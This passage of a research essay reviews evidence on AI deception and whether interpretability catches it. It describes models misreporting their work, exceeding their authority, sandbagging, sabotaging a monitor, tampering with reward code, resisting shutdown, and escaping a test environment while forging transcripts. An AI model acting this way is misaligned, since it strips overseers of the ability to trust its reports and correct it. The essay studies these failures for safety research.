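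These false reports are better candidates for deception than the invented court case. A model that says it ran the tests has access to a record of its own actions, which shows no tests. It might still have summarised the record carelessly. One way to check is to look at the direction of its mistakes, since a careless model should sometimes omit work it did. If nearly all the mistakes make the work look better, carelessness alone doesn't explain them. The cause could be a goal of the model's or a habit it learned because reports that sounded successful earned more reward.

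Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not forbidden is allowed. It lists deceptive reporting as one result, and most cases are mild, such as overstating confidence. OpenAI has a separate severity level for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. It simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, and neither model reached that level.

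Apollo Research tested specifically for strategic deception in six simulated environments. In a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. At the earlier rate, Astra would have falsified labels in about 34 of them, but it did so in none. This is the kind of control that Summerfield and his co-authors wanted. The result suggests that the falsification depended on what Astra took to be at stake, although the explanation may have just made it more careful. In some follow-up conversations, Astra also repeated a false claim to a human or withheld a correction, which a labelling mistake wouldn't explain. Apollo warned against treating the low rates as reassuring, because it had only three days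 and because Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

### What OpenAI meant about GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two areas, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It showed higher levels of deception, meaning it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, likewise describes two evaluations, one of whether the model stayed within its authorised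 scope and one of how it reported its actions.

The description became stronger as it spread. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote of "high levels of deception", although a rate can be higher than before and still be low, as when it rises from 1% to 2%. In Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model "tried to deceive OpenAI researchers". Jain, as Zeff reported her, had spoken of users and had not said that the model was trying to do anything. Gangwar's version turned a false report to a customer into an attempt to fool the people who oversee the model, which is much closer to deceptive alignment. The opening line of IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) did not use the word "deception" and said that the model could fail to give an accurate account of what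 it had done.

That plain description is alarming enough, because OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra to finish long tasks without help, and someone who gives it a day's work often has little besides its report to judge the result by. A company can have good reason to withhold such a model even if the model has no hidden goals, and none of Jain's reported remarks implies that Astra had any.

OpenAI gives two reasons in the GPT-6 Astra card for paying special attention to deception of users. The first is that a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise, which is clearly true. OpenAI also thinks this behaviour is a plausible proxy for a general tendency to put finishing a task ahead of safety, a claim that needs evidence. So far, misreporting and this tendency have mostly risen and fallen together. GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work more often than GPT-6 Astra, and it looked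 for a way around a blocking warning in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at both reporting its work accurately and staying within its authority.

The models OpenAI released in November fit the pattern less well. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A model can apparently become less candid about its work without becoming noticeably worse at respecting limits, so a company that measured only one of these could miss a change in the other.

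## What interpretability has done against particular failures

OpenAI measured the changes in GPT-6.2 by giving the models tasks and reading what they wrote. Supporters of interpretability expect that examining a model's internals will reveal things such tests miss for nearly every failure mode. We can check this one failure at a time by asking what researchers found inside the model and whether a simpler method would have found it too.

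### Hidden goals

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test, a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and trained it to exploit some of those quirks. The model then exploited others that it had only read about, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from the graders. They also trained it to keep this aim secret. Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden goal, and the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

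The three teams succeeded using SAEs, searches of the training data and clever prompting. It is hard to say how much the SAEs contributed, because the losing team had neither the weights nor the training data, and some of the training documents were suspicious enough to reveal the answer on their own.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the game with AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. A single auditor found the goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many auditors raised this to 42%. In one run, an interpretability tool suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the auditor confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding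 the goal. But it had developed the auditors on the same model, so they might do worse on another.

A much larger test followed in February 2026. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and a habit of inventing citations. Each model learned its behaviour either from documents that described it or from conversations that demonstrated it, and was then trained not to confess by one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. An AI investigator questioned each model, made ten guesses at its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

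With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator won 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It dropped the chat format and had the model continue raw text from various openings written by a second AI. The next two best tools also worked only with text. One had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the other supplied the first words of the model's answer.

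Tools that used the models' internals did less well. They helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, which penalised confessions directly, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. A steering vector meant to make the models honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have.

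SAEs helped in one case. With chat alone, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. It found the bias in 8 attempts with an SAE, and in 15 with two of the text-based tools. In another case, the model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a better one might have used the same evidence well.

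The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Marks and his colleagues also planted their goal with documents, and models trained that way turned out to be the easiest to audit. The original game may therefore have made interpretability look more effective than it is. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which tests its methods on the same 56 models, also finds that the changes from planting a behaviour are concentrated in the weights. So interpretability tools could do even worse on a hidden goal that arose naturally, but nobody has a confirmed example to test them on.

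### Sabotage and hidden abilities

Anthropic has also tested whether its usual audit would catch a model trying to harm the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's checks return nothing and said the monitor was fixed. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results.

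The researcher classified all five models correctly without examining their internals. The automated auditor's report identified only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. These saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, so the result is little evidence that the same approach would catch one that hides it carefully. It does set a baseline that an interpretability method would have to beat.

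A model that hides an ability is harder to catch. A model is sandbagging if it does worse on a test than it could, for example to conceal that it can help with a cyberattack. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 hours of work to find those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging.

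Talking to the models didn't expose the sandbaggers, because they had learned to imitate a weaker model and their mistakes looked genuine. Probes trained to recognise deception did better and correctly flagged one sandbagger. But the first team had also given some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these triggered the probes too. The second team couldn't tell which flags were correct.

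The team then had another 80 hours to train the models. Training on a single worked example of the test task restored the sandbaggers' full ability, but some honest models also improved, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. A developer who mainly wants to know what a model can do could train every model on a few examples before testing it, without investigating whether it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend roughly this for now, though they warn that it might not work as well on a model with its own reasons for sandbagging. They tried SAEs only after the answers had been revealed, which makes success much easier.

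### A model that recognises tests

The clearest success from studying model internals is still the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives a more complicated account than those two numbers alone.

The test consisted of 100 invented situations in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but in more than 80% of them it said it might be in a test. The researchers chose 14 directions in its activity that seemed related to this suspicion and subtracted them one at a time. Ten came from SAE features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one saying the AI was being tested and one saying it was having a conversation.

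Subtracting any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often. For most of them, the rate of misbehaviour stayed at 0% or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The researchers also adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effects they could without making the model incoherent. It seems better to read the 8% as the most misbehaviour they could induce in Sonnet 4.5 with this steering than as how often it would misbehave if it believed a situation was real.

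When the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength, the model never misbehaved, so the effect was not just general damage from steering. They couldn't fully rule out that a direction for "this is a test" might also represent something about behaving well. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have impaired its thinking.

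The effect of steering also varied between tests. In 50 situations that invited Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. In the test where steering raised it to 8–9%, Sonnet 4's rate was still higher, at about 11%. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it had also improved.

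*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also concludes that SAEs, despite years of work, did not beat a vector from a single pair of prompts. The system card doesn't rank the two methods, but it supports the weaker claim that SAEs had no obvious advantage over a method that takes two sentences to set up. The researchers scaled the two differently, which makes a close comparison unfair, and when they repeated the experiment in longer conversations, one SAE feature and one pair of prompts each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. SAEs were useful for discovery, since the researchers noticed the feature for suspicious content when its activity on these tests grew during training.

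Anthropic released the model anyway, but it changed its interpretation of the perfect score and called for more realistic tests and for audits of model internals to become standard before release. Developers could write more convincing tests, but models can recognise AI-written text, which rules out most of the easy ways to produce them. The DeepMind team couldn't think of any method that it expected to work better than steering.

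Reading what a model writes is enough to show that a test has stopped working. The system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, left out the full results of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail or murder. Haiku had often said it recognised the scenarios, so Anthropic assumed it usually recognised them even when it didn't say so, and didn't trust the results. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 also gave some idea of how much such awareness mattered.

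### Where SAEs lost to simpler methods

The DeepMind team had good reason to expect more from SAEs. An ordinary probe can rely on any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental ones. A probe that uses only a few readable features should be less likely to do this, so the team predicted that it would perform better on unfamiliar data. The main test was to recognise users with harmful intentions.

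*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that this prediction was mostly false. This is probably because an SAE discards part of the model's activity, while an ordinary probe can use all of it. The team mentions one exception, in which SAEs seemed better at spotting personal information, but they did worse than probes when the data was only in English.

SAEs also did poorly at unlearning. In a 2024 study, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy looked for the features that were active when a small model answered questions about dangerous biology. Switching these features off did nothing useful, so the researchers set them to negative values. The model then lost some of the knowledge, but the side effects on its other abilities were similar to or worse than those of an existing method. That method also works on the model's activity, by training the model to scramble it when dangerous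 subjects come up, and doesn't require anyone to know what individual features mean.

These results count against SAEs, not against looking inside models in general. The baseline that beat SAEs at detecting harmful users was itself a probe on the model's internal activity, and a developer can run such a probe on every request with little compute. Results like these led DeepMind's team to give SAEs a lower priority, though it still finds them useful for discovery.

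Simple directions have also had some success against everyday failures. Runjin Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), had two small models answer questions with instructions to flatter the user and then with instructions not to. They used the difference in the models' activity as a direction for sycophancy, and found one for hallucination in the same way. Subtracting a direction reduced the behaviour, and adding it during further training made the model less likely to pick up the behaviour from bad examples, apparently because the weights no longer had to change to produce it. Another AI did most of the scoring, and it is still uncertain whether this works as well on the largest models.

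### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some models, while working through a series of simple maths problems, would disable a script that was about to shut down their computer. The obvious worry was that the models wanted to survive.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated at DeepMind why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down. They first read its written reasoning, in which it mostly treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems. This suggested that the instructions were ambiguous, since one told the model to complete the task and another mentioned a shutdown that would prevent it. When they added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. If the model had been protecting itself, a clearer instruction would probably not have been enough.

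Explaining Gemini's behavior didn't require examining its internals, and it is hard to see what doing so would have added. But the explanation has limits, since a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* mentions that Palisade later found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisting even with the clearer instruction. The DeepMind team guesses that models trained heavily on code may treat the script as a puzzle, but it couldn't check without access to the models' internals. This would be a good case for interpretability, and OpenAI's own researchers are in a position to try it.

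### Audits and incidents in 2026

Anthropic has continued to look inside its models before releasing them. For Claude Opus 4.6, it used natural language autoencoders. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on the model's internals, according to a summary by hugobowne, in *Section 4b*. So Anthropic, at least, has adopted the recommendation from its Sonnet 4.5 audit.

Release decisions that depended on internal evidence are much harder to find. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, internal evidence made Anthropic less confident in one result but didn't change the outcome. An audit can be worthwhile even if it never stops a release, but supporters expected interpretability to provide grounds for stopping one, and so far those grounds have come from models' behaviour.

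Interpretability also played no part in the investigation of a serious incident. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they relied on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents wrote. METR's 91-page report never uses the word "interpretability" or "activation". The investigators couldn't even send questions to the main model involved.

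The transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents believed that a grader would read them and looked for ways to alter them, and METR found small successful forgeries in about 7% of those it evaluated. Henry sees this as a reason to read what a model computes as well as what it writes. That is a fair point, but nobody knows whether it would have worked. As he acknowledges, the DeepMind team has said that most interpretability methods work poorly on large models doing long tasks, and those were the conditions here. OpenAI said that its existing system for monitoring written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running, so the easiest improvement was to turn that system on.

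Anthropic is therefore unlikely to meet Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, unless the deadline extends through most of that year. On the AuditBench models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Anthropic's private tools are probably better than the ones in that test, and a skilled team would use them better than Claude Haiku did. But the public evidence falls far short of showing that most problems can be detected, and it comes largely from problems that researchers planted. It is too early to judge Amodei's longer-term forecast.

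### As written reasoning becomes less useful

Interpretability may become more important because the main alternative, reading the reasoning that models write out, is getting weaker. The shutdown study and OpenAI's monitoring system both depend on that written reasoning.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技 on AISI's latest tests, says that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

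AISI also asked models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated steps. It didn't read the model's internal activity either, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have helped.

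OpenAI expects the trend to continue. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that later training can give them more control over what they write. Both findings point towards models whose written reasoning is a poorer guide to their actual reasoning, though neither directly measures how hard a model is to monitor.

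Interpretability is the natural replacement for monitoring visible reasoning, but three assessments in 2026 agreed that it wasn't ready. In January, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advised developers to prefer designs that have to write out long reasoning until interpretability offers similar insight. In May, AISI's *Loss of Oversight* described methods that examine a model's internals as a promising backstop that was not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December several of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published with that paper, concludes that other methods cannot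 yet fully replace visible reasoning.

The growing need for interpretability is a strong argument for more work on it. That need doesn't make the existing tools any better, though supporters sometimes argue as if it did.

### The evidence by failure mode

In the table below, "shown" means reading or editing a model's internals revealed or reduced the failure, and no simpler method is known to do as well. "Partly shown" means the results were mixed, came only from small or artificial cases, or were matched by a simpler method. "Not tried" means the studies and investigations described here didn't use internals.

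| Failure mode | Has interpretability helped? | Evidence from model internals | What simpler methods did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising tests and behaving better in them | Shown, for one model | Steering Sonnet 4.5 raised misbehaviour from 0% to at most 8–9% on one test, slightly on a second and not at all on a third | Reading the model's words revealed the problem but not how much it mattered |
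| Hidden goals | Partly shown | Useful in the game by Marks and colleagues; in AuditBench, some help with the easiest models and slight harm with the hardest | Text-based tools did best in AuditBench |
| Hidden abilities | Partly shown | Probes flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms | Training on one worked example restored the hidden ability |
| Misuse | Partly shown | Ordinary probes can detect harmful requests; SAEs did worse at this and at unlearning | Trained classifiers also detect harmful text |
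| Goals that generalise wrongly | Partly shown | Blocking an unwanted concept during training kept a model from learning it | Removing the misleading cue from the data, where that is possible |
| Sycophancy and hallucination | Partly shown | Steering reduced both in small models | Ordinary conversation reliably exposed planted flattery |
| Open sabotage | Not tried | None | A researcher reading conversations caught all three saboteurs |
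| Resisting shutdown | Not tried | None | Reading the reasoning and clarifying the prompt stopped it in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not always in Codex models |
| Agents breaking out of a test | Not tried | None in the Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts explained much of it; OpenAI says monitoring would have caught it early |
| Deceptive alignment that arises in ordinary training | Not tried | None, because nobody has a confirmed case | None, for the same reason |

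## Whether findings on mild forms carry over to strategic deception

Nobody has a confirmed case of deceptive alignment to study, so researchers mostly study milder failures and lies they have asked models to tell. This work can fairly be called deception research if it helps us understand strategic deception, which it could do in three ways.

Mild failures such as sycophancy may share a cause inside the model with strategic deception. If so, the same parts of the network should be involved in both, and a detector trained on one should also catch the other. They may share a remedy, so that treating sycophancy also makes models less likely to deceive strategically. Or the mild failure may lead to the grave one. In that case, models that learn to be sycophantic should become more likely to deceive strategically than similar models that don't, and training away sycophancy early should prevent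 some of the strategic deception.

Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. Smoking causes both coughs and lung cancer, but cough syrup treats only the cough.

### Why models make things up

Hallucination has the weakest claim to a shared cause, because it doesn't require a goal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that a model trained to predict text will produce falsehoods even if everything in the text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Suppose we mix true statements with an equal number of random errors and sort them by how probable the model considers each one. Under fairly mild conditions,

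rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

A model can't tell true from false when the facts follow no pattern and it has had little chance to learn them, as with most people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage of training.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests give no credit for that. Kalai and his co-authors want test-makers to penalise wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, guessing is better than admitting ignorance only when the model is more than 75% sure. This should reduce hallucination, but it would do little about a model that knows the truth and hides it, because graders can only penalise falsehoods they recognise.

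Some hallucinations are closer to lies. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, and the models then defended their answers with false explanations. When asked about these mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had apparently committed to an answer too early and then justified it. They could often recognise the falsehood when asked separately, but this doesn't show that they recognised it while writing, or that they were trying to mislead anyone.

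### Knowing more without lying less

More capable models tend to know more facts. If factual error and lying had much the same cause, those models should also lie less. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately, which makes it possible to test this prediction.

Their benchmark has 1,500 examples. For each one, the researchers neutrally ask the model a factual question several times. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A separate prompt then pressures the model to say something else, for instance by having it reassure customers about a product. The model is accurate if its belief is true, and it lies if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

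Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. These models are now old, and the negative correlation doesn't show that size causes lying, since developers differ in how they train their models. But the results are good evidence that a developer can reduce factual errors without making a model any more honest.

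### A shared signal that something is false

The evidence for a shared cause is stronger for sycophancy. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examined whether models that agree with a false claim detect that it is false. The study covered attention heads, the components that move information between words, in 12 open models. It ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users who were right and users who were wrong. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads appeared in both rankings.

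Switching off the shared heads in one small model, Gemma-2-2B, raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy at judging statements. The heads seem to signal that a claim is wrong, which normally makes the model less likely to agree. Some of the same heads also mattered when the prompt told a model to lie.

This is the best evidence of a shared cause, but an honest model needs to recognise false statements as much as a dishonest one does. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls sycophancy strategic if the model represents what the user believes, expects a good outcome from agreeing, and agrees even though it represents the user as wrong. Pandey's results support the last condition. They don't show that the models expected a good outcome from agreeing, and none of the experiments involved a model deceiving someone for a goal of its own.

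Sycophancy may not have a single cause. When users gave opinions on questions with no right answer, Pandey found that many of the same heads were involved, but their signal pointed in an unrelated direction. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that agreement on facts and agreement on opinions look fairly similar inside one model and more distinct inside another. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also separates agreement from praise. If these behaviours work differently from each other, they are unlikely to all work like scheming.

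### Detectors trained on simple lies

Researchers can test for a shared cause more directly with lie detectors, by training them on one kind of lie and trying them on another. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that used only a model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions. It was trained on simple lies that models were prompted to tell. In role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to, the detector had an AUC of 0.76. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5.

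Apollo Research got much better results with probes in 2025. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave a model simple factual statements, told it to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to tell the two conditions apart. The probe scored above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reran this work in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) and found a mistake in the code that set the probe's alarm threshold. Apollo had reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. After the correction, it caught 73.2%.

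Cooney and his co-authors then trained 13 models to hide something. One hid that it was treating its user as a woman. It used the feminine form when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but answered no when she asked whether it knew her gender. Its written reasoning showed that this answer was false. Detectors that didn't read the models' reasoning had median accuracies of 81–85% on lies that models were prompted to tell, but only 50–65% on the trained models, where guessing would give 50%.

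Other tests suggest that different kinds of lies look different inside a model. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried a probe like Apollo's on ten sets of lies. Its average score was 0.689, but on MASK's questions about well-known facts it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. The best general-purpose probe they could find raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each kind of lie with hindsight raised it to 0.797.

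In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other kinds of lies, such as plain fabrications, and tested them on models that falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. On one model, most of the probes scored below 0.2, meaning they consistently rated the lies as more honest than the truth. A probe trained on examples of these denials scored about 0.95. The model's activity therefore did differ between lies and honest answers, but not in the way the other probes had learned to detect.

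A much larger effort, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026), had more success. It collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, in which most of the lies contradicted something clear from the conversation or from common knowledge. It also used more complicated probes, which could combine information from many words and layers, and tested them on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. In one test, two models each denied having a particular goal, one truthfully and one falsely, and the probe distinguished the lie from the truthful denial.

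This is good evidence that simple lies have something in common with lies about a hidden goal, and that narrow training data was part of the earlier problem. But Hollinsworth and colleagues did about as well on these eight models without a probe, by asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median score was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

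One of the eight models also showed how a probe could miss a hidden goal. The model steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to free users. A scheming model might similarly pass an audit if its goal becomes active only in other situations.

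Transfer can also work better one way than the other. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 told on instruction with lies it told spontaneously because the situation gave it a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine of about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies were 98% accurate on the instructed ones, but probes trained on the instructed lies were only 89% accurate on the spontaneous ones. The instructed lies generally gave better directions for steering. The study covers a single model in invented scenarios, but it suggests that researchers who can find spontaneous lies should train their detectors on them.

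### When the test examples are mislabelled

All these tests depend on correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label as strategic deception.

In one analogy, a model is like a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex without planning to deceive.

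A model that appears to lie may also be playing a role. In one MASK example, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House that has had a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, but it wrote the scene as fiction, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK counts this as a lie. When the DeepMind researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Ren and colleagues had checked their labels by asking GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, and its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. But this check doesn't distinguish lying from acting, because a model playing a role could also identify which of its statements were false.

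Apollo's insider-trading scenario has the same problem. The model plays an investment manager who receives an illegal tip, trades on it and hides this from a fictional boss. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the prompt supplied the role and the objective. The scenario shows that a model can write a consistent story about a deceiver, but it doesn't show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own.

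Sometimes a prompt changes what the model believes. When the DeepMind researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found Gemini very hard to convince otherwise. If Gemini believed them, it wasn't lying when it said that it was Qwen.

Label inflation can therefore affect severe forms of deception as well as mild ones. A detector that carries over from simple lies to "strategic deception" may only have carried over from one mild form to another. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid much of this problem by claiming only to detect statements that a model believes to be false. This more modest label leaves out a model that misleads people by choosing which truths to tell. Smith and his co-authors argue that nobody can currently show that a detector works on real schemers, though they don't predict that detectors will fail on them.

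### From flattery to tampering

The best-known test of whether mild misbehavior leads to serious misbehavior is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The model first learned to flatter users' political views, and later to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, without further training.

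The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of these it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A version that hadn't gone through the series never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

The experiment supports only a weak progression from flattery to tampering. The model tampered very rarely. It had also already practised falsifying records, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery alone would have led to tampering.

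Later experiments found larger effects from narrower training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. According to the summary in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the rate of such answers rose from 0% to about 20%. This effect, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment, did not occur when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as insecure, so the model probably generalized the kind of character that the examples implied.

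Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), which studied cheating on programming tasks. In 12% of trials, a model that had learned to cheat on these tasks also tried to sabotage research on detecting cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the cheating led to much less misbehaviour of other kinds.

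In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to linking false answers with strategic deception. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on wrong answers in medicine, mathematics and programming, and compared it with copies trained on correct ones. Training on wrong mathematics lowered the model's honesty score on one part of the MASK benchmark from 56.9 to 34.3. On another benchmark, training on subtly insecure code raised its rate of strategic deception from about 24% to 43%.

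The second result is weaker than it looks. Judging by the percentages, the benchmark has only about 45 questions on strategic deception. In another of their experiments, training the same model on ordinary, harmless instructions raised its rate from 23% to 33%. Adding bad medical answers to this harmless data had no consistent effect. The rate was 40% when the bad answers equalled 30% of the harmless data, but 23% when they equalled half of it.

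These studies show that training on one kind of bad behaviour can make others more common, but not that hallucination leads to scheming. The wrong answers in these experiments were ones a competent assistant should have known to avoid, whereas a model that invents a birthday may not know the real one. Betley's security-class result suggests that this difference matters. Sycophancy is a better candidate for a first step towards scheming, because the argument that models learn that pleasing falsehoods are rewarded applies to it directly.

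### Whether one treatment works for both

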